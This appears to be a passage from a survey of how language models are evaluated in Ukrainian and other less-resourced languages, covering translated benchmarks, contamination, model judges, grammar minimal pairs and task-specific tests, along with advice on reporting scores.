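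A model may understand prompts in one language but reply in another. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports safety tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Canada and elsewhere ran the tests. Both models seemed to understand prompts in Cantonese, an unlisted language for both, but rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One model answered 50% of the Cantonese prompts in English, 42% in Mandarin and 7% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. The other answered 3% in English, 43% in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of the two.

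A model can even pass a test because it misunderstood the question. In the French part of the exercise, testers told a model to avoid technical topics such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed moon landing. The model decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and that answer counted as safe.

### Stories, translations and code in 203 languages

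Mukherjee and colleagues asked five models which languages they support and also gave them tasks in 203 languages. The models wrote short stories, gave practice lessons to a language learner, translated to and from English, and wrote Python programs from a description. In the story and translation prompts, the researchers told the models to say so if they couldn't do the task, but they seldom did. Across all the tasks, the models usually attempted more than 94% of requests, and often more than 98%, but many of the answers were wrong.

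| Model | Translation from English (chrF++) | Translation into English (chrF++) | Programs with valid Python | Programs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 45.5 | 99.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.0 | 29.3 | 97.5% | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.6 | 24.3 | 98.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 25.0 | 31.1 | 86.9% | 59.4% |

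The models wrote most of the stories and lessons in the requested language and differed little on this. They differed more in translation, where an answer can be in the right language and still get the meaning wrong. Similarly, a model can write valid Python without having understood the description. GPT-5.4 was best at translation and Claude Opus 4.6 was best at code, so no single score ranks the models.

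Badly translated prompts may cause some of the failures. Mukherjee and colleagues used NLLB, a Meta translation model, to translate five prompt templates into 202 languages. An automatic quality score, which normally runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.49 for languages in the lowest resource class and 0.82 for those in the second highest. In a published example for Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, the instructions are in Indonesian and only the sentence to translate is in Acehnese.

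Among languages in the two lowest classes, better prompts were only weakly correlated with better results (at most 0.34), so bad prompts probably explain only part of the gap between small and large languages. But the automatic quality score may be unreliable in small languages, which would also weaken the correlation.

The scores for translation into English need particular caution. Gemini and Llama scored lower into English than from it, the reverse of the usual pattern. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.8 into English, nearly twice the score of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Comprehension alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the newer model may have handled the translated instructions badly.

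### Do maths and knowledge tests measure language?

Developers often report multilingual results on maths problems and exam questions. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) checked whether such results match what users prefer. They ranked three large open-weight models, each in a version with step-by-step reasoning and one without, on several tests and compared the rankings with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

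| Test | Correlation with users' ratings | Correlation with a similar English test |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24, competition maths translated from English | −0.09 | 0.94 |
| INCLUDE, exam questions written in each language | −0.26 | 0.83 |

The two tests ranked the models much as English tests of maths and knowledge did, but quite differently from how users ranked them. When the researchers sorted one model's maths errors by hand, they found that every error in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning rather than from misunderstanding the question. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

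These were strong models, and once a model reads a language well enough to follow the question, a maths score mostly measures maths ability. A weaker model, or one tested in a smaller language, may still fail the same test because it doesn't understand the question. A low score doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the question or got the maths wrong, so someone has to read the errors.

Skorobogat and colleagues propose round-trip translation instead. The model translates an English text into another language and back, and a second model compares the two English versions. The test needs no human translation, and the second model doesn't have to work in the other language. Open-weight models scored above 88 for widely used languages but below 50 for low-resource ones. Translations that score below 80 need human review.

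The round-trip ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings. With only six entries, that means the two rankings differed in the order of one adjacent pair. The comparison also covered just seven languages, all widely used, so it doesn't show that the method predicts what speakers of small languages would prefer.

Round-trip translation also tests meaning, not grammar. If a model wrote the non-standard *приймати участь* for "take part", it would probably translate the phrase back correctly, and the English would not show the error.

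### How much testing relies on translation

Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. They counted each language in each dataset as one entry and found that 56% of entries were translations from English, 36% were written in the language itself and 8% were partly adapted. Only 35% of the datasets were translations, but translated datasets tend to cover more languages.

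Most low-resource languages have few kinds of test. The 160 languages in the three lowest classes typically had tests for only one to three types of task, while the ten best-resourced languages had a median of 14. Ukrainian is one class above these three. In the lowest class, more than half of the entries were for translation or for classification tasks such as judging sentiment. Good results on those tasks would be weak evidence that a model can follow instructions or answer safely.

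The audit's figure for languages that appear in only one dataset contains an error. The paper gives it as 36% in several places and as "48 of 219 languages (37%)" in another. But 48 of 219 is 22%, and 36% of 219 is about 79. Since 48 is 37% of about 130, the two numbers may come from different versions of the count. Until the researchers correct the figure, it is safe to say that between a fifth and just over a third of the languages have only one dataset.

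### What translation does to a test

A translation error can change the correct answer to a test problem. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports such errors in MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. In one problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but in the German version every additional glass does. Another asks how many girls are not in the scouts, and the German version leaves out "not". A model that solves either German version correctly is marked wrong, because the test expects the answer to the original problem.

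The scoring program can also add errors. Peter and colleagues started with one that read numbers in the English format, so it read the French *2.000* (two thousand) as 2. With that program, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Reading French numbers correctly added 10 points to the French score, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The English score also rose slightly, and the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

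The corrected scores may be a little too high, because the revisions may have made some questions easier as well as more accurate. Peter and colleagues looked for errors in questions that most of the strong models got wrong, and kept revising those questions until models could solve them. Some gaps between languages remained after the corrections. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

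Translating a test can also reveal the answer through grammar. Suppose an English test asks a model to complete "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big." In Ukrainian, *кубок* (trophy) is masculine and *валіза* (suitcase) is feminine. If the translator writes *завеликий*, the masculine form of "too big", only *кубок* agrees with it. A model can then choose the right answer from the adjective's ending, without working out which object is too big.

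*Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) warns that several popular tests can give answers away like this. It also reports that some answers in the Ukrainian version of Global-MMLU, a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, don't fit their questions grammatically. The test's makers had translated questions and answers separately, mostly with Google Translate, and people had corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated text. Yukhymenko and colleagues recommend translating each question together with its answer options, and retranslated four tests this way into Ukrainian and seven other languages.

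Machine translation works better for some kinds of test than others. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) used an automatic quality score from 0 to 1 to check existing DeepL translations of five English tests into 20 European languages. The typical score for ARC, a set of short science questions, was 0.97 or 0.98 in every language. For HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a text, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.65, and 327 of the 10,042 items had an empty answer option in at least one language. Length may explain part of the difference, because HellaSwag's items are several times as long as ARC's and longer texts tended to get lower scores within each test.

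Even an accurate translation may not suit the place where people will use the model. In the safety institutes' exercise, a Cantonese prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry was meant to get the models to help with copyright infringement. But the institute checking the answers was in Canada, where the copyright had expired, so the request was not harmful there. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and that names, places and laws need adapting too.

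### When a translated test is still useful

A translated test has the same questions in every language, unlike tests written separately for each language. INCLUDE, for example, may have questions about driving rules in German and about another topic in French, so a difference between the two scores may come from the topics rather than the languages.

Translated tests work best for short questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as arithmetic or basic science. A speaker of the language should check at least a sample, especially the questions that several strong models get wrong. Translated tests are also reasonable for comparing two models in the same language, since the translation errors are the same for both. However, a model trained on machine-translated text may have an advantage. Translated tests are a poor choice for testing local knowledge or natural Ukrainian.

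### Test contamination can cross languages

If a model has trained on any version of a translated test, including the English original, its results on the other versions can be contaminated too. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, using Flores, a translation test that has the same sentences in about 200 languages. They compared BLOOMZ, whose developers included Flores in its later training, with Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers report no use of it.

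In a Flores test of translation between all pairs of 15 languages, BLOOMZ often scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into eight of them, including Tamil and Malayalam. But it scored close to zero on two other test sets when translating from English into Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. It had memorised the Flores sentences and couldn't really translate into these languages.

The memorised text helped even when the source language was new to the model. BLOOMZ had not been trained on Ewe or Māori, but it scored above 10 BLEU and beat Llama when translating from them into a few languages. Names and other recognisable words in the source sentence were probably enough to trigger the memorised translation.

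To check this explanation, Tan and colleagues trained Llama on Flores translations between English and ten other languages until it had memorised many of them. They then tested it on pairs without English, which this training had not included. BLEU rose for most of these pairs, by up to 16 points, but COMET, which compares meaning rather than exact wording, fell for most of them. The model was reproducing more of the reference text, but its translations were worse overall.

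A model that has memorised the Ukrainian side of Flores could therefore get inflated scores when translating into Ukrainian from any language. Testing only unusual language pairs would not prevent this.

Tan and colleagues suggest testing for memorisation by replacing the names in the source sentences and checking whether the score falls. With every name replaced, BLOOMZ lost 10 to 20 points. Llama also lost about 10, because the human translations used for scoring still contained the old names, so even a correct translation lost points. A drop in score is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. Stronger evidence would be a model writing the old name when the source contained a new one.

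Llama may not be a perfectly clean comparison either. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that earlier studies, which looked for overlapping text and similar signs, flagged all seven models they had checked on Flores, including Llama 3.1 8B. Uppadhyay's team instead compared a model's performance on the original items with its performance on nine paraphrases. This method flagged only 1.2% of the combinations of model and language on Flores, fewer than expected by chance. It flagged 67.9% on PAWS-X, a paraphrase test from 2019, and 45.5% on MGSM.

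These methods are hard to compare across languages because they need another model to write the paraphrases, which may be worse in small languages. Results from a second method, which asks the model to pick out the original wording, also depend on how the question is asked. Uppadhyay and colleagues showed models the same 100 English maths problems under two different dataset names, and one model's recognition rate changed by 23 percentage points. The safest check is to add an unpublished test, or texts written after the model's training data were collected.

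### Can another model mark the answers?

Open-ended writing is expensive to test because people have to read it. Many researchers instead use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used such judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23, researchers compared the judge with people or with known correct answers in at least one language. In two others, they checked only whether the judge was consistent, and in the remaining eight they did no direct check.

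The figure of 23 overstates how well researchers have tested these judges, because some checked only the easiest language. Mendonca and colleagues built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Of the eight papers without a check, one used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text, and another used three models to mark answers in Yoruba.

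Where researchers did test models as judges in smaller languages, the results were often poor. Watts and colleagues found that models agreed less with people when scoring individual answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Fu and Liu tested how consistent judges were across 25 languages and found an average agreement of about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Larger judges and multilingual training did not directly improve consistency. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, since it can make the same mistake in every language.

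The safety institutes compared their judge's labels with human labels in all ten languages. The labels differed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they differed in no more than 5%. Japanese has far more text online than Telugu, so plenty of text in a language doesn't guarantee a reliable judge.

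The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice, which the judge accepted. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. Farsi answers often explained first and refused later, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem impolite. Even a judge with good Farsi will undercount these refusals if it checks for an English style of refusal.

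Some disagreements may be human errors, because most languages in the exercise had few annotators and only one person evaluated the Farsi answers. Vij and colleagues recommend several annotators for each language, clearer rules for borderline cases and more than one run of each test.

Anyone using an automatic judge should have speakers of the language mark a sample of the same answers, and should report how often the speakers and the judge agree. Adding a second judge from another developer helps. Showing each pair of answers in both orders also helps, because judges can be biased towards the first answer. For Ukrainian, the sample should include fluent text with phrases copied from Russian, to check whether the judge detects them.

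## What do tests in Ukrainian show?

Ukrainian now has tests of grammar, emotion, school subjects, law and programming. Researchers built most of them from Ukrainian material instead of translating English tests, which avoids translation errors. But a score can depend more on the scoring method, the difficulty of the task or the model's size than on how well the model knows Ukrainian.

### Choosing the standard form

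Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 open-weight models on 1,444 minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one form, only one of which is standard, so guessing would score 0.5. For example, both of these mean "Oleh, come in":

- «Олеже, зайди» (standard)
- «Олег, зайди» (non-standard)

The standard sentence has the name in the vocative, the form used to address someone, while the other has it in the nominative, the form used for the subject of a sentence.

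A program generated the pairs from sentence templates. For three kinds of agreement, it filled the templates with correctly and incorrectly inflected words. For the vocative, it put names from a list into eight templates. The pairs on verb government (the case a verb requires) and calques (expressions copied from Russian) came from lists that the researchers compiled using Ukrainian usage handbooks. They left out items on which the handbooks disagreed.

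Two of the researchers then judged a quarter of the pairs without seeing the answer key, and agreed with each other 98% of the time. Both disagreed with the key on only four pairs, all about two words for "probably", and the team removed that group of pairs. Outside editors would have been a stronger check.

### Probability or a direct question?

Babarytskyi and colleagues scored every pair in two ways. In probability scoring, they added up the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of each sentence:

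log P(sentence) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A pair counted as correct if the standard sentence had the higher total. In prompted scoring, they showed the model both sentences, labelled with letters, asked in Ukrainian which one was standard, and compared the probabilities of the two letters as the answer.

Each model was given every pair twice, with the sentences swapped the second time. Order consistency is the share of pairs for which a model chose the same sentence both times. A model that picked letters at random would score about 50%, but ten of the 19 models scored below 5% because they almost always chose the same letter, whichever sentence it stood for. No base model reached 20%. The four models above 60% were all instruction-tuned and had at least 4 billion parameters.

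The base version of Gemma 3 12B scored 0.846 when asked, the third-highest result, but was consistent on only 19% of pairs. Babarytskyi and colleagues treat its high score as a side effect of its preference for one letter. That seems too strong, because they averaged the model's preference over both orders, and averaging cancels a constant preference for a letter. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 3 units of log-probability and the standard sentence by 1:

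- If the standard sentence is A, the model favours it by 1 + 3 = 4 and chooses it.
- If the standard sentence is B, the model favours it by 1 − 3 = −2 and chooses the other one.
- The average is 1, so the pair counts as correct.

A model that chose answers only by their letter would average about zero and score around 0.5. Gemma's score of 0.846 is therefore evidence that it is somewhat more likely to choose standard grammar, but that the order of the answers affects its choice more.

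Most tests show each question only once, and Gemma would have done much worse on one of those. It was right on all of the 19% of pairs it answered consistently, and one of its two answers was right on each of the other 81%. If each pair had been shown once, in random order, it would have scored about 19% + 81%/2, or 60%. Tests that ask a model to choose between two options should therefore show them in both orders.

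Instruction tuning made models more consistent, but five of the six models tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions had lower probability scores after tuning.

### Why is the vocative so hard?

The table gives average accuracy for all 19 models. The "per token" column uses each sentence's log-probability divided by its number of tokens, so longer sentences are not at a disadvantage.

| Type of pair | When asked | By probability | Per token | Number of pairs |
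|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.838 | 0.951 | 0.886 | 300 |
| Adjective agreement | 0.785 | 0.869 | 0.822 | 300 |
| Numeral and noun | 0.756 | 0.845 | 0.839 | 300 |
| Calques | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.649 | 184 |
| Verb government | 0.648 | 0.768 | 0.664 | 60 |
| Vocative | 0.325 | 0.153 | 0.323 | 300 |

On the vocative, the models did much worse than chance, giving the non-standard sentence a higher probability in about 85% of pairs. The 16 models without extra Ukrainian training scored only 0.079.

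This is partly because vocative forms are about half a token longer on average, and every extra token lowers a sentence's total probability. But those 16 models still scored only 0.227 when measured per token.

Word order may explain more of it. In «Олег, зайди», the name comes first, so the model assigns it a probability before anything shows that someone is being addressed. Many sentences begin with a nominative name because it is their subject, and far fewer begin with a vocative. The score therefore partly measures how common a form is at the start of a sentence. A template with the name at the end, such as «Зайди, Олеже», would be a fairer test.

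The scoring method can greatly change a model's result. The instruction-tuned version of Lapa scored 0.577 on the vocative by probability. When asked, it got 98.6% of all 1,444 pairs right, which is only about 20 errors. Even if all of those errors were among the 300 vocative pairs, it chose the vocative in at least 280 of them. It can evidently recognise the standard form much more often than its probabilities suggest.

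The researchers did not have any model write a letter or a greeting, so we don't know how often models make this mistake in practice. The results are a good reason to check how an assistant addresses its users by name.

### What further training on Ukrainian improved

Babarytskyi and colleagues also compared Lapa and a small version of MamayLM with the Gemma models they were built from. Both had gone through continued pre-training on Ukrainian. The table gives accuracy by probability before and after that training.

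| Type of pair | Gemma 3 4B → MamayLM | Gemma 3 12B → Lapa |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.997 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Adjective agreement | 0.897 → 0.987 | 0.970 → 0.993 |
| Numeral and noun | 0.907 → 0.957 | 0.937 → 0.983 |
| Calques | 0.772 → 0.940 | 0.853 → 0.951 |
| Verb government | 0.833 → 0.733 | 0.783 → 0.783 |
| Vocative | 0.247 → 0.510 | 0.267 → 0.560 |
| All pairs | 0.766 → 0.868 | 0.801 → 0.889 |

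The gains are too large to be due to chance, but they would have been smaller overall if the test had included fewer vocative pairs. Those pairs make up a fifth of the test and account for about half of MamayLM's overall gain and 70% of Lapa's.

How well Lapa handles the vocative is also uncertain, because the same base model scored 0.560 when judged by total probability and 0.950 when judged by probability per token. MamayLM's drop on verb government is only six pairs out of 60 and could be due to chance. INSAIT also merged several models to make MamayLM, so its gains may not all come from Ukrainian text.

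Further training fixed some calques but not others. The test has 46 of them, each in four sentences, and the models handled most of them well. These are five of the seven with average scores below 0.5:

| Meaning | Standard form | Non-standard form | Score, other models | Score, Lapa and MamayLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give an example | наводити приклад | приводити приклад | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| take an exam | складати іспит | здавати іспит | 0.41 | 0.92 |
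| all right | гаразд | ладно | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| bye | бувай | пока | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| raise an issue | порушити питання | підняти питання | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Babarytskyi and colleagues say that some forms persisted despite training because they are common in Ukrainian writing itself. For example, *підняти питання* is normal in journalism, so training a model on more Ukrainian web text will keep exposing it to the phrase. This is plausible, but the paper gives no counts of how often each form occurs. The last column is also based on only 12 answers per expression, from three models and four sentences.

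The study has other limits. The test sentences are short and simple, so a model that chooses well between them may still make mistakes in a long paragraph. The largest model tested has 12 billion parameters, and no closed models were included because the scoring method needs token probabilities.

### Expert questions and closed models

*Toward a Gold-Standard Benchmark for Evaluating Ukrainian Language Proficiency in LLMs* (Galeshchuk, Maksymiuk and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 347 multiple-choice questions that professional linguists had prepared on grammar, vocabulary and spelling. The smaller models scored at most 42.1%, and the best large one scored 59.6%. Guessing would score about 22%.

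These scores are much lower than those on minimal pairs, partly because each question can require more judgments. According to Babarytskyi and colleagues, a typical question asks which of four or five rows of words contains only correct forms, so answering it can take up to a dozen judgments. A model that judged each form with 95% accuracy would get all twelve right only 54% of the time, although it could sometimes pick the right row despite a mistake. A model that scores 59.6% may therefore know most individual forms, but it is far from an expert command of standard Ukrainian.

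For closed models, the most useful results come from tests in which they correct people's mistakes. *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested models on correcting 1,274 Ukrainian sentences while changing only clear errors. Precision is the share of a model's changes that matched the human corrections, and recall is the share of the human corrections that the model made. The main score, F0.5, combines the two and gives more weight to precision. The simple prompt in this table is in English, and the detailed one, which includes examples, is in Ukrainian.

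| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed rules and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.2 | 59.7 |

With the simple prompt, GPT-5.4 made 63% of the human corrections, but only 37% of its changes matched one. Much of the rest was unrequested rephrasing, which lowers the score even when the new wording is good Ukrainian. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model writes badly. Recall, the share of human corrections that a model made, is more informative. With the simple prompt in either language, the closed models' recall ranged from 46% to 67%, so even the best missed about a third of the corrections.

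Clear instructions reduced the rephrasing. The best result, 69.2, came from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long Ukrainian prompt that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped refine. This was below the 73.1 scored by a version of the much older mT5 that other researchers had trained specifically on Ukrainian corrections. The test sentences come from a public corpus, so the models may have been trained on them.

The developers of these closed models have since released newer ones, for which there are few Ukrainian results. A November 2026 blog post from Компьютерное Обозрение, *Opus очолив рейтинг моделей за знанням української*, ranks Claude Opus first among models for its Ukrainian, but this is weak evidence because the ranking is one blogger's own.

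Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched a national leaderboard in August 2026, described in InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026). The leaders it named, Google's Gemma 4, MamayLM and Lapa, were all open-weight models. dev.ua described an earlier version by the Lapa team, which also listed only open models. The national leaderboard was meant to avoid the errors that machine translation hides, but several of its tests, such as Belebele and MMLU, were originally written in English. A high rank therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a Ukrainian editor would rate the model's writing highly.

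### Recognising emotions in tweets

EmoBench-UA, the set of 4,949 tweets mentioned earlier, tests whether a model can tell which emotions a short text expresses. Dementieva and colleagues selected the tweets in several steps:

1. They started with a corpus of several hundred thousand Ukrainian tweets, and removed those with fewer than 5 words or at least 50, and those that a classifier rated as too toxic.
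2. They translated 10,000 of the remaining tweets into English with Meta's NLLB model, and used an English emotion classifier to pick about 5,000 that seemed likely to express emotion.
3. Five people labelled each tweet with one or more of six emotions (joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust and surprise) or with none.
4. The researchers kept only tweets whose labels had a confidence of at least 90%.

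The last step makes the test easier than real life, since it removes tweets on which people disagree.

Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for the six emotions and "none". F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers gave the language models instructions in English or Ukrainian, but the tweets were always in Ukrainian.

| Model | English instructions | Ukrainian instructions |
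|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, 7 billion | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| EuroLLM, 1.7 billion | 0.26 | 0.22 |

They also tested other methods, most of which learned from about half of the labelled tweets:

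| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Multilingual text-analysis models | Multilingual E5 large 0.62, LaBSE 0.57, XLM-RoBERTa large 0.54, Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa 0.52, Multilingual E5 base 0.46, mBERT 0.32, XLM-RoBERTa base 0.31, Glot500 0.13 |
| Ukrainian text-analysis models | UKR-RoBERTa 0.47, Geotrend-BERT 0.43 |
| Translation into English and an English classifier | 0.45 |
| Word statistics | Logistic regression 0.29, random forest 0.27, keyword list 0.22 |

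(The paper's scores for single emotions average about 0.6 for logistic regression and random forest, which doesn't fit their overall scores. They were probably calculated differently.)

EuroLLM lists Ukrainian as a supported language and Mistral 7B doesn't, yet Mistral scored higher. Mistral is also about four times the size, so we can learn little from its higher score about whether listing a language helps. Very small models often follow instructions poorly in any language, and EuroLLM scored about the same as a keyword list. A fair comparison would need a EuroLLM model of about Mistral's size.

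A model's skill at the task also affects its score. DeepSeek-R1-Llama, which DeepSeek trained with a focus on English and Chinese, scored 0.60, while Llama 3 with the same number of parameters scored 0.43. The two are based on slightly different versions of Llama, but the gap is more likely due to better reasoning than to better Ukrainian.

The English classifier could not read Ukrainian, but it matched Mistral's 0.45 when given machine translations of the texts. A system can therefore reach that score using only the general meaning that survives translation. Mistral's result is good evidence that it can get the gist of a short Ukrainian text, but not that it catches nuances or could write such a text itself.

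The 0.45 for translation is a rough figure, because the same translation model and English classifier helped select the tweets. Emotional tweets that the classifier missed were less likely to enter the test, which raises its measured recall. Tweets it wrongly labelled emotional stayed in, which lowers its measured precision.

A simple method also did well on CrossNews-UA, the test of similarity between news reports. Dementieva and colleagues translated summaries of the articles into Ukrainian and compared them by the words they shared. This method averaged 0.41 over the four questions, almost the same as Llama 3.1's 0.42.

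English examples translated into Ukrainian are a poor substitute for Ukrainian training data. When Dementieva and colleagues trained Multilingual E5 large on such translations, it scored 0.37 on the tweets, compared with 0.66 after training on real Ukrainian tweets. Both scores exclude disgust, which the English data did not cover. The English examples may also differ from the Ukrainian tweets in topic and labelling, so translation errors may not explain the whole gap.

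### School exams, court decisions and programming

*ZNO-Eval* (Syromiatnikov, Ruvinskaya and Troynina, 2024) was the first broad test of school subjects in Ukrainian, and used questions from Ukraine's national exams. It tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 120 questions each in Ukrainian language, mathematics and history, and 162 in geography. The models came close to the maximum in history and geography but had clear gaps in mathematics and Ukrainian language. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a model could answer questions on Ukrainian history well and still do worse on questions about the language. The questions come from past exams, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

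*Benchmarking Multimodal Models for Ukrainian Language Understanding Across Academic and Cultural Domains* (2025) presents a later test for models that can also read images, with more than 4,300 questions in 12 subjects. Only a few models beat the baseline.

To test models on law, Ovcharov built UA-Legal-Bench from 2,000 Ukrainian court decisions. The table gives the range of scores for the seven larger models he tested. Outcome scores are average F1 out of 100, and the rest are accuracy.

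| Task | Always giving the most common answer | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of case (4 options) | 25% | 96–97% | 97–98% |
| Type of judgment (4 options) | 47% | 74–84% | 77–93% |
| Subject of the case (22 options) | 31% | 44–51% | 49–56% |
| Outcome, from the facts alone (6 options) | 13 | 23–41 | 27–44 |

The models could evidently read Ukrainian legal text well enough to sort it. Even Ministral, with 8 billion parameters, scored 97.5% on identifying the type of case. But this task is easy, because a decision usually names the court and the laws involved.

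The scores for predicting outcomes are low, but they are little evidence of how well the models handle Ukrainian. The task is hard in any language, and Ovcharov had no scores from lawyers or from an English version to compare them with. Accuracy would also have been misleading. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 recognised no guilty verdicts but had the highest accuracy, 62%, mainly because it nearly always predicted that the court would grant the claim, which was the right answer in 61% of cases.

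The labels are uncertain too. A program assigned them by searching for set phrases and keywords. When Ovcharov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently label 50 decisions for each task, it agreed with the program on 70% of outcomes and 58% of subjects. If many labels are wrong, a model that classified every decision correctly would still get a mediocre score.

He also had models list the laws cited in each decision. Without examples, the scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.38, and a model with 3 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 675 billion. This may be because the expected answer format limits the scores more than how well the models read.

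*UA-Code-Bench* (Syromiatnikov and Ruvinskaya, 2025) tests programming with problems written in Ukrainian from Eolymp, a Ukrainian competition site. Thirteen models wrote Python programs, and the site ran them against hidden tests. Of the 486 problems with valid results, OpenAI's o3 solved 246, GPT-5 244 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 207. MamayLM, with 9 billion parameters, solved 16.

Syromiatnikov and Ruvinskaya's data suggest that most of the difficulty was in the programming, although they take the result as a sign of how hard it is to write code from instructions in a language like Ukrainian. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, with the same training in Ukrainian both times, solved 158 problems on a low reasoning setting and 208 on a medium one. MamayLM came last, even though its developers had trained it specifically for Ukrainian. Some failures had other causes, such as the 57 cases in which GPT-5 ran out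 of time or gave no complete program.

GPT-5's 50% measures how well it solves contest problems. The effect of Ukrainian on that score could be large or close to zero, because the test did not include the same problems in English.

### Which abilities are established?

The evidence is strongest for reading. Besides the legal and emotion tests, a 2026 competition tested systems on multiple-choice questions about Ukrainian PDF documents. In *Qwen Goes Brrr*, Bazdyrev, Kharytonov and colleagues (2026) combined a search program with Qwen3 32B, which correctly answered 96.7% of held-out questions. Good open-weight models can therefore find facts in ordinary Ukrainian documents, at least when a search program first picks out the relevant passages.

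There is also good evidence that the models handle basic agreement between words in short sentences, where most of them scored above 0.95 on subjects and verbs. There is fairly good evidence that they know Ukrainian history and geography, although the exam questions were public. Strong models can solve difficult problems posed in Ukrainian, but these tests didn't measure how much better they would do in English.

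These tests do not establish that models have a command of standard Ukrainian. Open models without extra Ukrainian training prefer some non-standard forms, and large models missed about 40% of the expert questions. The vocative results may not apply to large closed models, which nobody has tested on minimal pairs.

Writing is the least tested ability, and the available results concern translation. In *SimIdioms* (Petruniv, Makogon and Kyslyi, 2026), all six models were much worse at translating sentences with idioms into Ukrainian than out of it. *Semantic Fidelity Versus Literary Quality* (Chaplynskyi, Kulynych and colleagues, 2026) compares seven human translations of George Orwell's *Animal Farm* with three machine translations, by GPT-5.2, Lapa and the translation service DeepL. The machine translations scored highest on automatic metrics, but they were nearly identical to one another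 and their vocabulary was 18% less varied than that of the human translations. They also had 2.6 times fewer diminutives, which are common in Ukrainian. A language model used as a judge ranked the machine translations higher when it was given the English text, and the human ones higher when it was not.

A model that is translating has the original to follow, so even a good translation doesn't show that it can write well on its own. Bergmanis and colleagues had editors mark errors in models' free writing in Latvian and Estonian. None of the Ukrainian tests does this, so it is still unclear how many errors a model makes in a page of its own Ukrainian.

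## How should scores be compared and reported without overstating them?

Suppose a model answers 500 four-option questions about short news articles, once in English and once in Ukrainian, and gets 70% right in English and 62% in Ukrainian. These scores don't justify advertising the model as 89% as good in Ukrainian as in English (62/70 is 0.89), because guessing alone would get a quarter of the answers right, and the questions test only reading.

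### What to compare a score with

A score of 62% means little until we know how others would do on the same questions. This table adds more invented results for the same test.

| Who or what answers | Score | False conclusion that the comparison can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | The model understood every question it got right |
| A program that picks the option sharing the most words with the article | 38% | Any score above chance proves comprehension |
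| Ukrainian speakers | 93% | Every wrong answer is the model's mistake |
| The model, in English | 70% | Weak Ukrainian causes all the model's errors |
| The model, in Belarusian | 55% | The model must have trained on a lot of Ukrainian |
| The model, after machine translation of the Ukrainian into English | 67% | 62% is the best the model can do for a Ukrainian user |

The usual correction for guessing puts chance level at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

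corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

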